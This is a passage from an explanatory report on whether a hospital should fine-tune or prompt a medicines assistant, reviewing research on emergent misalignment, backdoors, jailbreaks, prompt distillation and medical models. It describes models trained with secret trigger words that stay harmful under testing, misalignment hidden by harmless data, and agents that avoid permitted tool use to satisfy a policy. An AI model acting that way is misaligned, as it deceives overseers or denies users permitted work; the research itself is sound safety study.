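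Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect, making all 12 models significantly worse. This is partly unsurprising, because the test covers harm and safety, which the models had learned directly from the medical data to disregard. Scores also fell for seven of the 12 models on a separate test of truthfulness, which is better evidence that the damage spread to other subjects.

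*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on small details of the training data. Much of the rapid recovery that misaligned models seemed to make after a few good examples came from a difference in reply length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far. One theory is that a general change of character takes a smaller adjustment to the weights than learning to misbehave only in code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some evidence of a shared mechanism. Of the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most closely tied to the bad answers, three were the same in every fine-tuned model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the competing theories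 rest on different models and datasets, so the existing results can't settle which is right.

The hospital would train on good advice, so the extreme outcomes are unlikely. It should worry more about errors in its data. Wrong answers copied from old ward chats could teach the model a few wrong doses and also affect its behaviour more broadly, and reading the examples may not reveal every problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 paper in Nature, describes training a model only on number sequences written by a misaligned model. This could pass on the misalignment even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A hospital that has another model write its examples should know how that model behaves.

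### Drift after correct training

Even correct examples can make a model less consistent. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. The researchers defined stability as

R = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. After training on insecure code, R fell by 75% on average. After training on secure code, which was meant as the harmless control, it still fell by 60%. A fall of 60% means that the spread of the repeated answers grew to 2.5 times its original size.

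When repeated ratings disagreed, they usually differed by one point after training on secure code, but more often by two or more after training on insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings of the same statement by the same character varied by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, in two cases after training on secure code, and in none before training.

Ordinary tests would have missed this. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered a simple table-lookup task correctly 300 times out of 300. The hospital's model could likewise keep its pharmacology score while its other answers became less consistent. The experiment measured role-play, though, so it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would apply a dosing rule less consistently.

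The training settings may explain some of the loss. After the same secure-code training, judges' ratings of Qwen3's coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100, which suggests that the settings were too aggressive for that model. Costa and Vicente also trained two Qwen models on good medical advice with a lower learning rate and larger batches, and stability fell by only 26%. They changed both the data and the settings, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

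In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of loss affects the damage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with six methods on four subjects, including school mathematics, and measured the results after various amounts of training. They then tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Up to 50,000 tokens of training, the jailbreaks worked about equally often across the methods. With more training, models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO became more vulnerable, and those trained with ORPO resisted best. At 800,000 tokens on mathematics, the jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model, but it solved only 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, a remedy described below, the jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

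The differences between methods look much smaller when the same experiment's results are averaged across all amounts of training and all five jailbreaks. In mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after plain supervised fine-tuning and 10.1% after inoculation prompting. In engineering, law and cybersecurity, the averages for all six methods fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The jailbreak results alone are not enough for the hospital to choose a method.

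The evidence on personality is clearer. Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how closely each model's answers matched narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased the match at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, even though the training data contained only correct work. Neither ORPO nor a penalty for departing from the original model produced a significant change. ORPO had the advantage of using pairs of safe and unsafe replies, which supervised fine-tuning did not, but DPO used such pairs too and still increased the match. At 200 tokens each, the hospital's 2,000 conversations would total 400,000 tokens, about where the increase began.

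### Mixing in safety data

The simplest remedy is to add examples of good behaviour to the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples to the dataset reduced the rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed ordinary harmless conversations into training data that causes emergent misalignment. Randomly chosen conversations helped only moderately and made the models' replies less coherent. The researchers got their best overall results by choosing replies to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and leaving out refusals. Training time grows in proportion to the amount of data added, and the hospital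 would first have to deliberately train some misaligned models to choose the replies.

Mixing harmless chat into the training data can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on harmless chat afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, a model first trained entirely on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the same coding prompt.

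If a hospital fine-tuned a model on old chats, and one ward's chats contained bad advice, the model might pass a general test but misbehave only on questions worded like that ward's.

### Penalties for departing from the original model

Another remedy adds a term to the loss that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original's:

L = L_SFT + λ·D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. With an adapter, the software can get the original model's probabilities by running each example again with the adapter switched off, which takes more computing time but little extra memory.

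The penalty prevented emergent misalignment well in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, but it also held back learning on an artificial arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. The hospital could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the original model would begin a dose 80% of the time and a referral 20% of the time, and the hospital wants 1% and 99%. The divergence is then

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54

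The penalty can stay at zero on questions about adults, where the hospital wants no change, so it most strongly discourages the one change the hospital is trying to make. The hospital could apply the penalty only to questions about adults, but the model would then be freer to drift on the rest. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that misalignment can return after a little further training without the penalty.

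### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, with an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model then tends to connect the behaviour with that instruction, which the deployer leaves out when the model is in use. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The technique needs only a line of text and no extra data.

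The model still learns the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it back, and that even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt with the opposite meaning can also trigger the behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to claim to be Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the trained models almost never made the claim. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back in a substantial share of replies, although the results varied greatly between training runs. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and training on a model's own prompted answers also reduced the problem.

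*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another experiment in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to carry out explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

This could be a serious problem for the hospital. Suppose it trained its model on old chats in which the assistant stated children's doses, and inoculated them with the line "State doses for children." The deployed model's system prompt would say "Never state a dose for a child." That resembles the training line closely enough that it might trigger the behaviour it forbids. Removing those chats from the training data would be safer.

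### Shorter or gentler training

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend saving copies of the model during training and keeping the last one that shows no significant misalignment. In the seven insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, the copies they kept had learned 93% of the coding task on average. But the safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so the hospital would have to test many copies to find it. In the runs with reckless medical advice, no copy had learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

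Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, coding performance kept improving after misalignment had begun, so stopping early would have lost some of that improvement.

Customers of a fine-tuning service may not have access to copies of the model saved partway through training, but they may be able to lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

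### Testing after every run

Even with these remedies, developers still need to test each finished model, because a good result from one training run is weak evidence about the next. Two runs with the same data and settings can turn out differently. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not with the other.

The hospital would need to repeat its tests on the dosing rule, ordinary questions about adults, and dangerous requests, and compare each result with the original model's. It should also put unrelated questions into the format of its training conversations, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only in that format. Each retraining adds the work of running these tests and having someone read the failures.

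Testing can still miss deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of refusals and 100 harmful examples that each contained three secret words. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests in the ordinary test and to 63.3% when the requests included the secret words. A tester who doesn't know the words is unlikely to find them, so the hospital also has to control who can add examples to its training data.

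## Experiments comparing prompting with training for the same behaviour

A hospital could write a rule about children's doses into a system prompt, train the rule into the model's weights, or do both. To find out which works best, it would have to compare all three on the same base model, with the same rule and similar effort put into each, and count both violations and over-refusals. Few published experiments do all of this.

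### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of prompting with training has to use the same base model for both, because a prompt can help one model and harm another. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models on 200 security incidents each, with and without a written policy in the prompt. GPT-5.2 broke the rules slightly less often with the policy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them much more often.

Effort is harder to equalise. A researcher who spends a month on training data and ten minutes on a prompt will partly measure the difference in effort. If the hospital trains its model on 2,000 conversations, someone should also test prompts on those conversations and revise the prompts after reading the failures. The final test then needs questions that weren't in those conversations.

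*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that stronger safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound risky, so a comparison should measure over-refusal as well as violations. Suppose the hospital asks each version 1,000 questions about children and 1,000 about adults. The prompted model states 30 forbidden doses and refuses 20 adult questions, while the trained model states 10 forbidden doses and refuses 120 adult questions. A stricter prompt might have achieved the same result as training, so the hospital should adjust the prompt until both versions refuse about the same number of adult questions, and then compare the violations.

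Experiments also need to score the prompted and trained versions by the same measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored fine-tuned models with two automatic judges, one for harmful content and one for refusals. The models often gave safe answers without refusing. In the smallest model, harmful content and refusals both became rarer during training, so the model would seem safer by the first measure and less safe by the second.

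Ideally, the hospital would test the original and trained models, each with and without the rule in its prompt. It would then also learn whether prompting and training work better together, which is plausible because training such as IH-Challenge makes models follow their prompts more reliably.

### A Harvard course experiment

A student in a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether prompts could replace safety training. The experiment used two models, each with about 8 billion weights and trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. RealSafe-R1-8B had extra training in refusing harmful requests, while DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training. The student wrote three prompts: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless; a list of eight principles; and thirty lines of detailed rules. The student then tested each model in eight settings: with no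 prompt, with each prompt alone, and with every combination of prompts.

In each setting, the model answered 500 questions: 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that sounded risky, and 100 difficult general questions. One of the harmless questions was how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. The student ran the test three times with fresh samples. With suitable prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on harmful requests. It also refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the ordinary ones.

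The result is encouraging for prompts, but RealSafe was built from Llama 3.1 8B and the other model from Qwen3-8B, so the difference in caution could come from the safety training or from the starting model. A fairer test would apply the safety training to a copy of one model and the prompts to the original. RealSafe was also easy to beat on over-refusal, since it refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests. The results varied so much between runs that the student did no significance tests.

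The prompts had much less effect on RealSafe's over-refusal. If a hospital's training makes its model too cautious, the hospital may therefore struggle to correct this with a prompt, although none of the student's prompts was written to reduce over-refusal. The student also tried the prompts on larger models. On the hardest harmless requests, the principles led to the fewest refusals in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules led to the fewest in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Equal effort therefore has to include trying several prompts on the model in question.

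### Trained personas

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with training while keeping the base model fixed, and the results favoured training. They gave three small open-weight models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, each described in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in character, and preference training taught the small model to favour those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those.

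The researchers compared the trained models with models given a system prompt and models using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. They asked each version 500 questions, adding one of eight instructions to drop its persona, such as to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier predicted the persona from the reply. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

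Another test gave the trained model an ordinary reply from the original model and asked it to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a persona's replies it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training on self-written text, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. These figures compare two amounts of training, so they don't measure an advantage over prompts. In a separate comparison with prompting, a judge model rated the trained model's replies more coherent 89.2% of the time for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma.

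The instruction to drop the act also conflicts with a prompted model's system prompt, whereas a trained model can obey the user and stay in character because the persona has become its ordinary way of responding. The experiment is good evidence that training changes a model's default behaviour, but weaker evidence that a trained model will refuse a user who openly asks it to break a rule.

Adopting a persona is also different from obeying a prohibition. When Maiya and colleagues asked differently trained versions of Llama where to buy steroids, all of them declined and differed only in manner. Breaking a prohibition even once can do harm, as when a medicines assistant states a child's dose, whereas a sarcastic assistant that gives one plain answer does none.

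Prompts may also be particularly weak at shaping a model's manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined GPT-4o as a partner for personal reflection in two studies with different prompts. When the prompts set different countable limits, such as a maximum of two sentences per reply, the model's behaviour changed to match. It did not follow instructions about its disposition, such as not being overly agreeable. The participants also differed between the studies, so the prompts may not explain all of the change. The hospital's rule is closer to a countable limit because a tester can check whether a reply contains a dose, so training may have less of an advantage there than it had with personas.

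### Prompt distillation

Prompt distillation allows a more direct comparison because it trains a model to respond without a prompt as it did with one. According to *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers first used it to reproduce the effect of a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Let p₀ be the original model, which keeps its weights and sees the system prompt s. Let p_θ be a copy that sees only the user's message x. Training adjusts the copy's weights θ to reduce the average, over many messages, of

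KL(p₀(·|s,x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) = Σ_y p₀(y|s,x) · log [p₀(y|s,x) / p_θ(y|x)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, but here minimising it moves the copy towards the original model's behaviour with the prompt. Only p_θ changes in training, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising −Σ_y p₀(y|s,x) log p_θ(y|x). The hospital could therefore collect replies from its prompted model and fine-tune the copy on them in the usual way, with the prompt removed. With access to the full token probabilities, it can also compare the two models at every token, as *Prompt Baking* (2024) does, which gives more information per reply.

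If the hospital trained the model with the rule always in the context and then removed the rule before deployment, the model would face a situation it had not trained for. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) describes this mismatch and tests one remedy, which is to include the prompt in only half of the training examples.

The method copies the prompted model's mistakes along with its good behaviour. Suppose that, on some question, a dose has a probability of 0.8 without the prompt and 0.1 with it, and the only alternative is a referral. At the start of training, the divergence is

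0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15

The divergence falls to zero when the copy, like the prompted model, states a dose 10% of the time. If the copy improved further and stated a dose only 1% of the time, the divergence would rise to about 0.14, so training would push the copy back towards 10%. The hospital can avoid this by deleting replies that state a child's dose before training, but then it is correcting the prompted model as well as copying it.

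After distillation, developers also can no longer read the rule as text or edit it easily. As with other fine-tuning, the learned behaviour may not hold on questions very different from those used in training.

### Weak prompts and strong prompts

How well distillation works depends heavily on the prompt. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained small reasoning models with prompts of different strengths. In their method, the copy writes a reply without the prompt, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the prompted original at each step. This lets the copy learn from its own mistakes. For example, if it starts a reply by giving a child's dose, the prompted original may favour stopping and referring the nurse to the pharmacist.

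On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild prompt turned an unsafe reply into a safe one for 11% of harmful requests, compared with 77.5% for a strict prompt. In one test, the model trained with the mild prompt still gave harmful replies to 73.0% of requests, compared with 5.1% for the model trained with the strict prompt. The paper's detailed results also show over-refusal rising with stronger prompts, although the paper reports no corresponding rise. On one set of harmless requests, the average refusal rate was 0.3% after training with the mild prompt and 23.5% after training with the strict one, though the second figure varied widely with the mix of training data.

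Training can also use information that a system prompt doesn't have. Fu and colleagues gave the original model one instruction for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, so it never had to tell them apart, but the trained copy had to learn the distinction. The hospital could likewise label each training question as being about a child or an adult, even if the question gives only a weight, whereas nobody supplies that label when a nurse types a question.

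In the main experiment, the method reduced the average rate of harmful replies from Qwen3-8B from 27.3% to 1.9% and raised over-refusal from 0.8% to 6.2%. The results don't include the original model with the strict prompt, so it's unclear whether training worked better than the prompt the model learned from. Determined users could still get harmful replies from the trained model. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one worked on 61.6% of 159 harmful requests.

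### Comparisons on the same model

Two experiments compare an original model, the same model with a prompt, and a version trained to behave as if it had the prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used medical exam questions and a hate speech classification task, with prompts that earlier researchers had already optimised for these tasks. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, used safety policies on topics such as violence, privacy and misinformation. They trained their models on reasoning that the original models had written when given the policies.

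| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Safe replies, DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 70.8% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Safe replies, DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 80.0% | 93.6% | 97.0% |

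The first four rows give accuracy, and the last two give the share of replies that a guard model judged safe. Training beat prompting in five of the six rows, but in most of them the prompt alone produced much of the gain.

The trained models in the first four rows did better than the prompted models they copied, which imitation alone would not explain. For a related experiment, Ye and colleagues suggest that the training questions provided an extra learning signal. The prompted model never had those questions, so the comparison was not quite equal. Each test had 500 questions, so every score has a margin of error of about four points and the smaller gaps are uncertain. The scores in the medical rows measure medical knowledge rather than obedience to a rule.

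Pathmanathan and Huang's safety comparison is closer to the hospital's problem. The 7B model's unsafe replies fell from 6.4% with the prompt to 3.0% with training, but the main results don't report how many harmless requests the trained model began to refuse (over-refusal). Training also reduced the average number of tokens used per question from about 2,082 to about 633.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method addresses another drawback of training, which arises when users need different sets of rules. Ten optional policies can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and training a model for each combination would be impractical. With a prompt, a developer can switch a policy on or off by adding or deleting a paragraph. Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained a separate network to produce an adapter for whichever policies are switched on. With all of them on, 90.1% of the smaller model's replies and 97.6%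 of the larger one's were safe.

No published experiment appears to compare prompting with training for a prohibition like the hospital's in medicine, law or another regulated field, using the same base model, putting equal effort into each method and measuring both kinds of error. The evidence suggests that training often works better, but most of that evidence comes from small models. Training would have less to improve in a current flagship model that follows its prompt almost perfectly.

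Training may also lose its advantage over prompting on unfamiliar material. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared small classifiers trained to recognise unsafe prompts with a prompted model of 8 billion weights. The best classifier scored 7.8 points higher than the prompted model on prompts like those in the training data, but the prompted model did better on two of three outside collections. The prompted model was about 20 times larger, came from another model family and may have seen those collections in pretraining, so the reversal may not come from prompting itself. The hospital's test should still include wards and wordings that are absent from its training data.

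### Training agents on a written policy

Over-refusal is harder to spot in agents, because an agent can follow a rule by no longer using the tool the rule covers. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. A program checked every action against a written security policy. Preference training then favoured successful runs that followed the policy over runs that broke it. Each run that broke the policy was cut off just after the forbidden action.

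Training the agent on only 113 pairs, each with a preferred run and a rejected run that violated the policy, reduced the share of runs with a violation from 37.2% to 10.3% on new tasks. When the rejected runs were failures without a violation, the share was still 31.9%, so most of the improvement came from showing the model examples of policy violations. The experiment didn't test the untrained agent with the policy as a prompt, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement prompting could have achieved.

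Overall task success rose slightly, but part of the gain came from the agent avoiding actions. Permitted uses of the tool for sending money fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as adding a calendar entry, success fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu found that a model must be trained on both permitted and forbidden uses of a tool to learn to tell them apart, and that even this is not always enough. If the hospital trained its agent on blocked prescriptions for children, it would also have to check that the agent still filled in prescriptions for adults.

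## Whether specialised models outperform general ones in their own field

Many deployers consider a specialised model because they expect it to know more about their field. The hospital might expect a medical model to be better at spotting a dangerous interaction between two adult medicines. Whether the medical model is better depends largely on which general model the hospital would otherwise use.

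### The early contest

The best-known early case for medical models is Google's Med-PaLM, a general model adapted to medicine and introduced in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In finance, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights, trained from scratch on data that was about half financial text. The model beat comparable open models on financial tasks.

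General models soon overtook both Med-PaLM 2 and BloombergGPT. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) got 90.2% on MedQA from GPT-4 without changing its weights. Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%, so GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors. For each exam question, their software added similar practice questions to the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 had written. It then asked the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took the most common answer. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 also beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks they could compare.

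These comparisons don't show that specialised training is useless. The medical prompts included solved medical questions, so GPT-4 also used data from the field, but in its context instead of its weights. GPT-4 also differed from the models it was compared with in many ways besides its lack of specialised training, so a fair test again needs specialised and general versions of the same base model.

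### The same model with and without medical training

Google's MedGemma models allow a direct comparison because they are versions of its general Gemma 3 models adapted to medicine. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested the smallest pair, with 4 billion weights each, on all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. Each model answered every question three times with retrieval and three times without. Without retrieval, MedGemma scored 53.3% and Gemma 46.4%, a difference of 6.8 points before rounding.

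Of the 375 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, MedGemma got 231 and Gemma got 144. If medical training had made no difference, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. A hospital that switched from Gemma to MedGemma would get more correct answers overall, but it would also see new errors on questions Gemma had answered correctly.

Retrieval didn't significantly help either model. When the software gave the models up to three passages from explanations of other medical exam questions, Gemma answered 11 more questions correctly and MedGemma 24 fewer. Buskila suggests several possible reasons: the exam mostly tests reasoning, the passages weren't authoritative, and a small model may struggle to use extra text.

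Documents made much more difference in a task that depended on them. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the main conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5. When the models had only the title and worked step by step from what they knew, the 27-billion-weight MedGemma beat its general counterpart by 0.40 points. When they also had the abstracts of all the original studies, the lead shrank to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. The abstracts raised the general model's score by 0.81 and MedGemma's by 0.54.

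Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, obtained a similar result with exams that test French medical students on reading research critically. Each of the 534 questions was about a scientific article and could have more than one correct option. With the full article in the prompt, the larger MedGemma chose exactly the right options for 28% of the questions, and Gemma for 27%.

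| Test | Documents supplied | Gemma | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exam questions, 4B models | None | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| US exam questions, 4B models | Up to three retrieved passages | 47.3% | 51.4% |
| Meta-analysis conclusions, 27B models | None | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Meta-analysis conclusions, 27B models | Five per search, some irrelevant | 2.37 | 2.68 |
| Meta-analysis conclusions, 27B models | All the original abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 |
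| French critical-reading exam, 27B models | The full article | 27% | 28% |

The advantage of medical training was smallest when the model had exactly the right documents (fifth row). A hospital's search software will sometimes return the wrong ones, so the fourth row is more relevant to a hospital. In that row, Ha and colleagues' software searched a collection of 25,000 abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and MedGemma led by 0.31. With ten documents per search, the lead was 0.15. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the data can't show how much of the advantage remains when retrieval is imperfect.

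For the hospital, this suggests that the benefit of medical training depends on the question. Any competent model can find the usual adult dose of a medicine in the formulary. Medical training may help more with working out which of a patient's ten medicines might be causing a new symptom, because that is more like an exam question.

Medical training did not help the models recognise false documents. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts, and all seven models turned the false claims into coherent conclusions. MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, well below their scores when they answered directly from the title. The models had been told to draw a conclusion from the abstracts, so they were partly doing as instructed. Even so, the hospital shouldn't expect a medical model to notice if someone has tampered with the formulary.

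### The size and age of the base model

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, six of them tuned for medicine, on 30 sets of medical tasks. It ranked the models by win rate, which reflects how a model does against the others rather than the share of questions it gets right. The table compares five of the medical models with their general base models on the 19 sets that have definite answers.

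| Medical model | Base model | Base win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Four of the five medical models beat their base models. The gains look smaller for the larger models, perhaps because a large general model has already learned more medicine in pretraining. But the evidence for that trend is thin, since it comes from five pairs of base and medical models from several developers. The figures for AntAngelMed are also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.487 for its base model and 0.489 for the medical version, almost no gain.

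The age of the base model can matter more than the medical training. Baichuan-M2 gained 0.052 over Qwen 2.5, the model it was built from. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 0.559, 0.059 above Qwen 2.5 and just ahead of Baichuan-M2. Part of both gains may come from reasoning rather than medical knowledge, because Baichuan-M2 and the newer Qwen model both reason before they answer and Qwen 2.5 doesn't.

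On MedMeta, the medical model MedGemma 27B also did no better than Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third its size. Both scored 2.72 when given all the abstracts, and without documents Qwen scored 2.27 and MedGemma 2.17. Google's general model Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 without documents. One of the three judges was also a Gemini model and might have favoured it, but Ha and colleagues checked the judges against people with medical or biological training on a sample of conclusions and found no systematic bias.

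Medical models did better on tasks that require a written answer, such as replying to a patient's question. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.476 against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, and Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 against 0.516 for its base model. Other language models graded the answers, so part of the medical models' lead may come from a writing style that those graders score highly. A hospital assistant answers in writing, so these results are at least as relevant to it as the exam scores.

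General models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic still took the top five places on the tasks with definite answers, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth. On written answers, Baichuan-M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Newer flagship models have since replaced all of these. Warner and colleagues expect that medical training would improve the best general models too, but a hospital can't test this on a closed model whose provider doesn't offer fine-tuning.

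A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers therefore has good reason to try a medical one. If it can use a current flagship, none of these comparisons suggests that a smaller medical model would have more medical knowledge. The hospital would also have to repeat the comparison whenever a better general model came out, because a medical model keeps the strengths and weaknesses of its base model.

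### A medical model that did worse on medical terms

Specialised training can also fail to improve knowledge of the field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version tuned on medical text. In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

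In the other test, the models read an extract from a patient's notes and classified a word in it as specialist jargon or not. Half the words were jargon, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. Of the 368 words that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it classified as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". The general model mostly made the opposite error, failing to flag everyday words that have a special meaning in medicine.

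UltraMedical was also overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 80%, but UltraMedical was right less often than its probabilities implied, especially when they were high. If the hospital set its software to show confident answers immediately and send doubtful ones to a pharmacist, too many wrong answers could be shown without a pharmacist checking them. A confidence threshold chosen for the general model wouldn't be safe for the medical one.

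Keng and Sun then identified the components of each model that contributed most to its answers. The two models relied on largely the same components, but UltraMedical gave too much weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weight of each component's contribution, without any other training, raised UltraMedical's score from 53.1% to 56.1%. Apparently the model still had the medical knowledge, but the tuning had biased how it used that knowledge.

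This is one model with one training recipe, and Keng and Sun can't be sure that the medical data caused the decline. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results weren't reliable enough to use. Bonzi and colleagues also found a medical model that scored lower than a general one. II-Medical-8B answered 13% of the French exam questions exactly right, while the general Qwen3-8B answered 19%. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score to 35%, a much larger change than any difference between a medical model and its base in that study.

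### Five doctors played by one general model

Microsoft has tried to improve diagnosis by organising how a general model works. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, MAI-DxO, in which one off-the-shelf model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after every finding. The second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the requests are valid and consistent. After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

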